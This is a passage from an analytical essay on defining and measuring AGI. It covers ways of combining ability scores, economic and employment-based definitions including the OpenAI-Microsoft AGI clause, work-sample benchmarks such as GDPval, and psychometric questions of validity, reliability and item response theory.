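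Testers also have to decide which tools people may use and how much time they get. One reader of Todd's essay commented that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and even more capable with mathematical software. The same AI system could fall from the 90th percentile to the 40th if the testers gave people more time or better tools.

### Combining the abilities

To judge from a profile whether a system is an AGI, someone has to decide whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the marks, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean of the ten scores, so a system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets 90%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product, gives the same system zero.

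| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Weakest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scores of 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine of 100%, one of 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| Nine of 100%, one of 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| Nine of 100%, one of 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem. They say a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do, so they recommend publishing the profile as well as the total.

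Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants a single number that penalises uneven profiles. The means in the table all belong to one family. For scores s₁ to s₁₀, it is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches zero, and the lowest score as p approaches negative infinity. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. His 58% total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the current paper's.

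A mean that multiplies the scores becomes zero if any score is zero, and one that divides by them becomes undefined. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one millionth of a perfect score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% of a perfect score would have given about 39%, and with one trillionth, about 4%. The 16% is therefore mostly a result of the replacement value he chose.

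A small change in the list of abilities can have an even larger effect. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces a list of 16 broad human abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. In this list, long-term storage and retrieval are one ability. Other versions of the theory separate them, as *A Definition of AGI* does. If we merge them and give GPT-5 the average of its two scores, its memory is no better, and its arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean rises from zero to 54%.

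Fourati supports his measure, which gives GPT-5 24%, by pointing out that the model's ARC-AGI-2 results, 10% to 18% depending on the version, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, and there is no reason for it to equal an average over ten abilities.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and scores a system by its worst result in each. To reach a given level, the system has to pass a threshold in every family, rather than on an average across abilities. This makes it easy to see which weakness keeps a system from a higher level, but one badly designed test can disqualify a capable system because only the worst result in each family counts.

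A strict penalty for weaknesses also misclassifies some people. Fourati argues that an AI that fails completely in perception or long-term memory can't count as general. By the same reasoning, a deaf mathematician who scores zero for auditory processing would lack general intelligence. A defender could reply that deafness affects the ears and not the mind, or that the mathematician can sign and read. But then the definition needs a rule for which inputs a system can do without, and that rule should also apply to a machine that can't hear.

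The best way to combine scores depends on their purpose. If a job needs all ten abilities, a system that scores zero on any of them can't do it, so multiplying the scores makes sense. But many tasks need only three or four abilities, and a system can do those tasks very well whatever its other scores. Burnell and colleagues expect a significant weakness in any of the faculties they list to prevent a system from doing some things that most people can do, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how each faculty affects real work. Until they do, a profile with a stated minimum for each ability is more informative than a single number.

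### Do machines have the same abilities?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ from one another. If everyone remembered faces equally well, test scores would not vary, and factor analysis would not identify memory for faces as an ability. A list based on the theory can therefore omit things that every healthy adult can do but a machine can't. Todd suspects that a system could score 100% on the ten abilities and still not be an AGI because it lacked abilities that are hard to test.

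A machine may also have one ability without another that accompanies it in people. People normally read with their eyes, but a language model receives text directly. GPT-4 scored 6 out of 10 for reading and writing and zero for visual processing.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean that abilities are correlated, not that someone has many of them. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores. Krakauer treated AI models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Among 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation.

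This has a simpler explanation than general intelligence, although it looks like even stronger evidence for it than psychologists have found in people. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will rise together. The models also learn from overlapping data, and their developers aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Krakauer found that the factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. He compared only eight earlier models with four later ones, and he regards his results as provisional. They don't establish whether machine abilities divide up as human ones do.

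On this view, AGI means matching a well-educated adult, so a list of what such adults can do is the right checklist even if a machine's abilities are not organised like a person's. The assumption that they are organised alike matters more when testers use a few tasks to judge a whole ability. Psychologists have evidence that people who can repeat a long string of digits tend to do well on other memory tasks. A machine might repeat thousands of digits and fail the other tasks, so testers need to check whether the connection holds for machines. Morris and colleagues warn that many psychological tests may not be valid for computers.

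Burnell and colleagues rely less on differences between healthy people, because they also draw on brain imaging, computational models and studies of patients. Patients who have lost an ability can reveal it even when nearly everyone else has it. Burnell and colleagues' list still comes entirely from research on humans, and they accept that some of it may not be relevant to machines.

### Equal weights and non-human strengths

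The theory doesn't imply that speed matters as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Moderate changes don't affect GPT-5's total much. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage would reduce it from 57% to 52%, and dropping speed would raise it to 60%. But the model's scores on individual abilities range from 0% to 100%, so extreme weights could give it almost any total.

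The weights within an ability also reflect a view about what intelligence is. Adaptation, the skill of inferring a rule from feedback, is worth 1% of the total. If GPT-5 had learned new rules as well as Astra did in ARC-AGI-3's games, it might have gained a single point. Chollet would consider this kind of learning much more central to intelligence than knowledge of history, which is worth 2%.

Fixing the list of abilities in advance has an advantage, whatever their weights, because a company can't then pass by selecting the abilities at which its system excels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this point and also distinguishes breadth in this sense, which means covering many kinds of ability, from coping with unfamiliar conditions.

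A human-centred list also misses what machines do better than people, or what people can't do at all. GPT-5 already has the full 10% for mathematics, so a later model that proves important new theorems can't score higher there. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are defining human-level AI, and that they use "superintelligence" for systems that go far beyond it. That is a fair defence of a threshold, but their score still can't rank systems by intelligence in general, because one of two systems with the same total may be far more capable in the areas where both have full marks.

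Burnell and colleagues plan to look for ways that later versions of their proposal could include abilities people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers and producing images directly. Morris and colleagues include such abilities at the Superhuman level, where a system might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. Neither approach deals with a machine that has remarkable non-human abilities but is poor at human ones. Wang's intelligent extraterrestrial might be such a case, and it would score badly under all three proposals.

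### Capacity, with test results as evidence

All three proposals define intelligence by what a system can do, so they are capacity definitions, even though they use what systems do in tests as evidence. A system that scores low may still have the ability if the test conditions were unsuitable. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but added that it might be only Competent in practice because most users found it hard to write good prompts. Yet they want benchmarks to approximate performance in use instead of ideal performance. DALL-E 2 would get the lower rating on a benchmark with ordinary users, so they still have to decide whether a skilled user is a suitable test condition.

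Like Burnell and colleagues, they are interested only in what a system achieves, not in how it does so. This is capacity in Block's behavioural sense, which doesn't rule out a lookup table. Hendrycks and colleagues care more about the mechanism. They want to know whether a system has the underlying ability, and criticise "capability contortions", in which one ability hides the lack of another. For example, a model may keep weeks of documents in its working memory because it can't store anything permanently, or search the internet because it can't reliably recall facts.

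One of their memory tasks is to recall a grocery list after a delay. A model would answer correctly if its software had saved the list in a file. Burnell and colleagues, who test whole systems, could accept the answer if the people in the sample were also allowed to take notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the file a contortion, since they suggest that real long-term memory might require continually adjusting the model itself. Similarly, a person with amnesia could read the list from a notebook, but few people would say their memory had recovered.

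## Economic definitions: work, wages and profit

People who define AGI economically ask whether a machine can do work that somebody would pay for, or has already done it. They care little how the machine does the work, much as employers seldom care whether a bookkeeper remembers last month's invoices or looks them up, as long as the accounts are right.

It is easy to confuse three claims: that a system could do paid work, that it has replaced workers, and that it has earned money. If a program translates contracts into Finnish, the claim that it could do a translator's job is about its capacity, and may be true before anyone has bought it. The claims that it has replaced translators and that it has earned money are about outcomes, the first in the labour market and the second in its owner's accounts.

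A translation program can meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others. It might translate as well as a professional but get no work because courts accept only sworn translators. An agency might replace its translators with a program that does the job worse but costs almost nothing. The program's owner might lose money on every contract, or profit from translating menus that no restaurant would have paid a person to translate.

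### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson meant his employment test to replace the Turing test. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could perform acceptably. His sample of jobs included dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor, so the test covers both physical and office work. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

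The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that Nilsson later proposed to test not whether machines had actually taken over jobs but "whether or not we have the capability to automate them", partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the making of buggy whips did. This makes his test capacity-based. A job that disappears because nobody wants the product is not evidence of what machines can do.

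The same essay suggests giving machines the vocational exam for each job on an agreed list, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. This would turn Nilsson's capacity definition into an operational one. The essay admits that this would be a little unfair, because no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. An unusually skilled person might pass nearly any one of them after a lifetime of training, and an AGI could presumably train much faster. But if the machine may train for each job, the examiners have to decide how much training to allow, which again raises Chollet's question of how efficiently the machine learns.

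### High-level machine intelligence

Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard, *high-level machine intelligence*, which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that writes excellent reports for $10,000 each does not meet this standard if human workers charge less.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by people, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of researchers. The median estimate was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor." Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires economic deployment.

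The 69-year gap between the survey's estimates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation probably reflects the wording of the questions more than any forecast of slow adoption, so it is not a good illustration of the difference between capacity and outcome. For both milestones, the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The question on high-level machine intelligence asked about every *task*, while the one on full automation asked about every *occupation*. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, unless an occupation is more than the tasks that make it up. The estimates are also old, and they can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the estimate for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer and the one for full automation 48 years closer.

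### What counts as "most" work?

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Systems that only equal humans do not qualify, but the Charter does not specify which humans systems must outperform. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) note in *Pathways to AGI* that definitions of this kind could refer to the best person at each task, an average person or one chosen at random.

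Paraphrases often change the standard. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a person. This version is clearly a capacity definition, accepts equal performance and leaves out physical work. A system might meet Fortune's version and fail the Charter's on all three points.

"Most" is also ambiguous. For example, in a hypothetical economy with ten occupations, people work 100 hours and earn $3,000 in total. An AI system has mastered six of the occupations.

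| Occupation | Mastered? | Hours | Hourly wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Yes | 8 | $50 | $400 |
| Accountant | Yes | 7 | $40 | $280 |
| Lawyer | Yes | 4 | $80 | $320 |
| Financial analyst | Yes | 5 | $62 | $310 |
| Translator | Yes | 3 | $30 | $90 |
| Office clerk | Yes | 8 | $20 | $160 |
| Nurse | No | 15 | $30 | $450 |
| Builder | No | 15 | $26 | $390 |
| Care worker | No | 20 | $18 | $360 |
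| Cleaner | No | 15 | $16 | $240 |
| **The six mastered occupations** | | **35 (35%)** | | **$1,560 (52%)** |

The system has mastered most of the work if we count occupations (60%) or wages (52%), but not if we count hours (35%). Counting occupations is the least defensible method, because it depends on how statisticians divide up jobs. If they listed office cleaners, hotel cleaners and window cleaners separately, the system would have mastered only half of the occupations (six of twelve). Wages fit the phrase "economically valuable" best, but hours are a better guide to how many people might have to find other work.

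Suppose that employers give the system a quarter of the hours in each of the six occupations, and that wages stay the same. The system has then replaced 8.75 hours of human work, worth $390, or 13% of all wages. If its owner charges a tenth of what the workers earned and computing costs $45, the owner takes in $39 and loses $6. It would be true to say that the system can do most of the economy's work by value, that it has replaced about an eighth of that work, or that it is a commercial failure.

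### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft AI, proposed a test that judges a system by its results. He thinks the Turing test can't show whether a system can plan over long periods. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) describes his "modern Turing test", in which an AI system receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. It would think of a product, plan how to sell it online, find manufacturers and list it for sale. Suleyman would take success as a sign of "artificial capable intelligence". According to Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, he uses this term for programs that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention. He regards this as a nearer and more useful goal than AGI.

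In 2023 he expected an AI system to pass within two years. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he still called this the next big milestone he was watching for. By then he had added the word "legally", which rules out making the money through crime.

The test requires a long chain of different skills, and a bank balance is harder to dispute than a judge's impression. But a single pass could be luck. An agent that makes only fair bets, which neither gain nor lose money on average, has up to a 10% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million, for example by staking everything on a one-in-ten bet. If twenty agents did this, at least three would succeed about a third of the time, and at least five about 4% of the time. To show skill, a developer might therefore need five successes in twenty attempts, which would put $2 million at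 stake. Forbidding gambling would not rule out luck, because ordinary business decisions such as launching a new product are also gambles.

Most people would fail this test, so a definition of intelligence based on it would exclude them. The test's difficulty also depends on how many others are attempting it. If thousands of agents looked for the same gap in the market for kitchen gadgets, competition would close the gap, and agents that passed in January might fail in June without becoming less capable.

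### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included a definition of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and some of its rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when AGI was reached. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it used the definition in OpenAI's Charter, except that it refers to one system and the Charter to "systems".

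The companies did not publish their next definition of AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the passage, which put those profits at about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's account of the report, the profit requirement applied in addition to the Charter's wording.

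The $100 billion figure came from a limit on investors' returns, so it has no particular connection with intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about that much in 2024, mainly from advertising, though its search engine was not considered an AGI. OpenAI was losing money at the time of the report and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so an AI system that could do every job might not have qualified for years. The words "ability to generate" might have allowed it to qualify sooner, but the parties would then have had to agree on a profit forecast instead of reading profits from the accounts.

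Before October 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would do so too early. The companies changed this in a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would now have to verify the claim. Several terms depended on the result:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
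- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, Azure, would last until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived.

The announcement named no members of the panel and no standard for them to apply. The panel reduced OpenAI's control over the decision without making the definition any clearer. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to want an early verdict, which would end its payments, and Microsoft a reason to want a late one. Fletcher and Vu Khan suggest that such a threshold may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do, even when the technology has not changed. They also mention that Musk claimed in court filings that GPT-4 and two of its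 successors had already achieved a form of AGI, so he too had a stake in the definition.

The clause lasted six more months in this form. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The statement did not mention AGI. Exame (2026) reported that the panel no longer existed and that OpenAI no longer had to announce that it had reached AGI. In September, OpenAI's president suggested that AGI might have arrived with GPT-6 Astra, but by then no payment to Microsoft depended on whether it had.

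The difficulty of defining AGI explains at most part of the clause's failure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* relays a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. Still, the companies had by then tried a verbal definition, a sum of money and a panel of experts, and they replaced all of these with dates. Both sides can easily check a date, and neither can bring it forward by making claims about a model. A research group can use a definition that leaves borderline cases open, but when billions of dollars depend on those cases, each side will pay lawyers to argue about them.

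### Why define AGI by work at all?

Despite this history, economic definitions have much in their favour. A government planning for unemployment, pensions or tax revenue needs to know how much paid work machines can do. It can't learn this from a profile of ten cognitive abilities or a score on unfamiliar games. Work is also highly varied, and includes difficulties that test designers tend to leave out, such as angry customers, missing documents and contradictory instructions.

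Success at work is also hard to fake. A developer can raise a benchmark score by training a model on similar questions, but a company that pays for finished accounts will notice if they are wrong, and it brings new problems every month. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, based his "Economic Turing Test" on this kind of judgement. As Fletcher and Vu Khan describe it, an AI agent passes if it does a job without revealing what it is and the employer hires it. Unlike the judges in Turing's test, the employer has wages at stake. Mann says that "transformative AI" will have arrived once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money involved.

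Faking commercial success is expensive but possible. A start-up can hide human workers behind a product it sells as AI, or attract customers by charging much less than the product costs to run. Buyers may also take months to discover that a system's legal advice was bad. Market evidence is most convincing when customers have renewed their contracts at a price that covers the costs and someone has checked how much of the work humans did.

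### When price, law and trust decide the outcome

The more a definition relies on outcomes rather than capacity, the more it measures things other than the machine. METR's *AGI* distinguishes definitions based on capabilities from those based on economic effects. Its examples of economic definitions are the $100 billion in profits and a 10% growth rate in the world economy, a measure associated with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. METR expects AGI's effects on wages and employment to depend on how fast firms adopt it, how fast its abilities advance and what regulators allow.

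If only licensed people could legally sign legal documents, lawyers would stay in work however good an AI system became. If patients refused to talk to machines, a system that had mastered nursing might never replace a nurse. It would be odd to say that the system became less intelligent when the law passed, or more intelligent when patients changed their minds. A capacity definition is therefore better for measuring intelligence, while forecasting tax revenue requires one based on economic outcomes.

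The Foresight Institute uses the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage to argue that people might keep some jobs even if machines were better at all of them. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 20 contracts or write 10 reports, while a person can draft one contract or write two reports. Writing a report takes the machine as long as drafting two contracts, but it takes the person only as long as drafting half a contract. If machine time is scarce, a firm that wants both should have the machine draft the contracts and the person write the reports.

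This depends on machine time being scarce. A firm that can rent another hour of it for less than the wages for two reports has no reason to employ the person. The same page quotes the economist Robin Hanson's view that machines could eventually do almost all jobs for less than people need to live on. Until then, machines could outperform people at most work, as the Charter requires, while most people still had jobs.

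### A bundle of narrow tools

Suppose that six programs, one for each occupation, had mastered the work in the invented economy, and that the accounting program could do only accounts. Together they would cover 52% of wages. They might well satisfy the Charter, which refers to "systems", but the 2019 contract referred to a single system. A company could try to meet the contract's wording by putting all six behind one chat window.

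*What is AGI?* describes something similar called "Kludge AI", a large collection of the best narrow programs. MIRI denies that it would be generally intelligent, because it might not be able to handle unfamiliar problems or apply what it had learned in one field to another. A defender of economic definitions may answer that real jobs are too unpredictable for narrow programs, so anything able to do most of them must be general. But people have wrongly assumed before that particular tasks required general intelligence. In 1958, Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Driving also seemed to require general intelligence, until Google's engineers made it easier by mapping nearly every road in detail beforehand.

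The same might happen in one occupation after another. A better test for telling a bundle from a general system would give both a job that did not exist when their developers built them, with the training a new employee would get. The accounting program would be useless at it. This test adds a learning requirement to the economic definition, which suggests that the list of jobs was a proxy for generality.

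### Work that loses its value, and work without a wage

Economic value is also a poor fixed standard, because automation changes it. Suppose competition halves the price of work in the six mastered occupations while the amount of work stays the same. That work would be worth $780 out of $2,220, or 35% of the total. The system would no longer do most of the economically valuable work, because automation had lowered the price of the work it does. Since that work's share began at 52%, a price fall of only 8% would take it below half.

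The obvious remedy is to fix the weights at pre-automation wages, much as statisticians use a base year to measure growth, but these weights go out of date as jobs change. The list would still include Nilsson's buggy-whip makers long after demand for them had disappeared, and it would omit occupations that AI had created.

Wages also don't measure unpaid work, so childcare counts when a neighbour is paid to do it but not when the child's father does it. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, group the Charter's definition with Nilsson's and Suleyman's tests as definitions based on economic value, and object that the Charter's definition assumes other kinds of work are less valuable. Morris and colleagues also want the tasks in a definition of AGI to reflect what people value besides money. Leaving out unpaid work does no harm in a forecast of wages, but it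 makes little sense in a definition of intelligence, because looking after a child takes the same abilities whether or not anyone pays for it.

### Testing systems on samples of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index try to measure AI's capacity for work directly, without waiting for firms to adopt it. Both give AI systems examples of paid work to complete and have people judge the results.

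GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. OpenAI chose occupations that have high total wages and consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same field then compared the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

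Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index a month later. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, including animations, architectural designs and video games. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours. Evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

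The results of about 48% and 2.5% are compatible because the two tests sample different kinds of work. GDPval mostly requires documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit language models, and supplies the background files. Many of the freelance projects require specialised software and a finished product with several parts that fit together. One corrupted file or missing scene can make an otherwise good project worthless to a client. The larger projects also give a system more chances to make such a mistake. If any error spoils the result, a system that completes each step correctly 90% of the time will succeed on only about 12% of twenty-step tasks.

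Both figures come from the models of autumn 2025, so they don't describe current systems. Neither is a percentage of all the work that AI can do. GDPval excludes occupations that are mainly physical, so in the invented economy it could cover the work of developers and accountants but almost none of the work of builders or cleaners. Its tasks also come with clear instructions, while much of a professional's job is finding out what the client wants. Even a perfect score on both tests would not show whether employers had replaced anyone, because neither test accounts for the cost of checking the work or for who is liable when it goes wrong.

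## What turns a score into a measurement of intelligence

A client who needs animations can mostly rely on a system's success rate on past animation projects, because the test consists of the kind of work the client wants done. Treating the same figure as a measure of planning ability or general intelligence is a further claim that needs more evidence. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what that evidence should be.

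### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because it predicts how well they will do the job. The employer needs only a correlation between test scores and job performance. Psychologists can't check a test of anxiety or intelligence this simply, because no single outcome settles how anxious or intelligent someone is. They have to defend an interpretation of the score instead, a process Cronbach and Meehl call construct validation.

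They imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when somebody tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students have more to fear from failing. Suppose the scores also correlate with how much painful electric shocks impair students' thinking, and with how tense their fraternity brothers consider them, but hardly at all with their career aims. Anxiety, but not ambition, would explain this pattern.

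If a high score on a mathematics benchmark reflects mathematical ability, the model should do about as well when somebody rewords the questions or changes the names in them, whereas its score should fall if it memorised the answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which such apparently meaningless changes shifted scores drastically. These shifts are evidence against reading the original scores as measures of ability alone.

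A test can become more trustworthy than the judgements that first supported it. Early thermometers were credible because their readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. The readings then proved more regular than touch (samples of one material always melted at nearly the same reading), and a theory of moving particles eventually explained why mercury expands. Intelligence tests followed a similar path. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would look for another influence on the child's schoolwork or the teachers' judgement. An AI benchmark could likewise come to correct our impressions of which systems are intelligent, but its scores would first have to show similar regularities.

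*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a stricter standard, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. But reading ability doesn't make feet grow, so shoe size is not a valid measure of it. Correlations like those in the anxiety example can support a causal claim, but they can't replace it.

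So if machines have no single attribute corresponding to "general intelligence", no test of it can be valid, however useful its predictions. Boring's dictum avoids this risk only by dropping the claim that an attribute lies behind the score. Cronbach and Meehl's method is still the natural way to gather evidence for the causal claim, so testers don't have to choose between the two papers.

### Consistent scores can still mislead

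A measure is *reliable* if it gives nearly the same result each time someone repeats it. Shoe size is very reliable, since a child's feet are the same length today and tomorrow, but it isn't a valid measure of reading ability.

Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task, particularly if the task has many steps. Scores also vary by chance with the choice of questions. A model that would solve 60% of all questions of some kind will usually score between about 50% and 70% on a random hundred of them, so a lead of five points on such a test is weak evidence that one model is better. On 10,000 questions, the same model would usually score between 59% and 61%. But if the model had seen the answers in training, the longer test would only give a more precise estimate of how much it had memorised.

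### Ranking and equal units

A reliable and valid score may still do no more than rank systems. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. An *interval* scale also has equal units, so a rise of 10 degrees Celsius means the same anywhere on the thermometer. A *ratio* scale has a true zero as well, which makes it sensible to say that one thing has twice as much of an attribute as another. (Water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the point at which water freezes.)

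A percentage point rarely represents the same amount of ability across a benchmark's whole scale. If a benchmark has 90 easy questions and 10 very hard ones, a model may need only a slight improvement to go from 80% to 90% but a huge one to go from 90% to 100%. Comparing scores from different benchmarks is even harder. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) notes that 70% on one set of logical reasoning tests does not necessarily show more ability than 50% on another.

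*Item response theory*, which psychologists use to design and score tests, separates the ability of whoever takes the test from the difficulty of each question. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose someone with an ability of 1 answers a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Then e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 gives a 73% chance of success. If the difficulty rises to 1, the chance falls to 50%, so a question's difficulty is the ability at which success and failure are equally likely. If the difficulty stays at 0 and the discrimination rises to 2, the chance becomes 88%, and someone with an ability of −1 would have a 12% chance.

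Kearns uses a version of the formula that allows for guessing. On a question with four options, a guesser succeeds a quarter of the time, so the formula applies only to the remaining three quarters. The 73% then becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80%.

On a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, people with abilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% chance of answering correctly. Each one-point increase in ability adds less to the percentage than the last, but multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. This constant ratio does not by itself show that the theory's units of ability are equal.

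METR's time horizon curve predicts the chance that a model will complete a task from the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Ability is the logarithm of the model's time horizon, and difficulty is the logarithm of the time the task takes a skilled person. The step from eight hours to sixteen is the same size as the step from one to two in logarithms, but eight times as big in hours. Rewriting the formula in hours would not change its predictions, so the results don't show which steps represent equal gains in ability.

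Physicists could use laws to help choose a temperature scale. Mercury readings, for instance, rise almost in proportion to changes in the pressure of a gas. The closest thing to such a law for language models relates their performance to their number of parameters, but this relationship is too loose to define a unit of ability. When Kearns fitted it to 19 reasoning and language tasks, size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

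### Questions that treat people and models differently

The formula assumes that a question is equally difficult for everyone who takes the test, which is often doubtful when both people and AI systems take it. Suppose a short reasoning test has two questions, each with a discrimination of 1. The first is a puzzle with a difficulty of 0 for both people and the model. The second also requires reasoning, but it depends on an obscure chemistry fact that few people know and that appeared many times in the model's training data. Its difficulty is 2 for people and −2 for the model.

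| | Reasoning ability | Chance on the puzzle | Chance on the chemistry question | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 50% | 12% | 31% |
| Ben | 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| The model | 0 | 50% | 88% | 69% |

The model reasons no better than Anna and worse than Ben, but it outscores both of them. A tester who had worked out from human results what each score meant would make an even larger error and credit the model with an ability of 2, because a person needs that ability to average 69% on this test.

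This test lacks *measurement invariance*, which requires a test to relate to the construct in the same way in every group compared. One way to detect this is to compare people and models who do equally well on the puzzle and check whether they still differ on the chemistry question. Anna and the model still differ, at 12% and 88%.

That comparison shows that the two questions give conflicting results, but not which question is at fault. If we trusted the chemistry question and gave it a difficulty of 2 for everyone, the model's 88% would imply an ability of 4, and its 50% on the puzzle would mean that puzzles of this kind are unusually hard for models. This explanation fits the same percentages exactly. The statistics can't decide between the explanations, but an experiment can help. If testers gave everyone the chemical fact and the gap disappeared, they would have good evidence that knowledge,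 not reasoning, had caused it.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found signs of a similar problem in psychological questionnaires. They analysed the responses of 50 language models to 45 questionnaires written for people. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores, even though the questionnaires covered several areas of psychology. It seemed partly to reflect how readily a model agrees with statements about feelings and bodily experiences. A person who agrees that their heart races before exams may be anxious, but the same answer from a language model can't be read that way because the model has no body. Questionnaires like these have no right answers, so this is only indirect evidence about tests of ability.

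### Do AI systems have one general ability?

A single score for machine intelligence would be easier to justify if machines that were strong in one ability also tended to be strong in others. Krakauer found a dominant factor among 19 models, which suggests that they do, although steady progress over time could also produce it. Earlier researchers had looked for such a factor in other models and tests.

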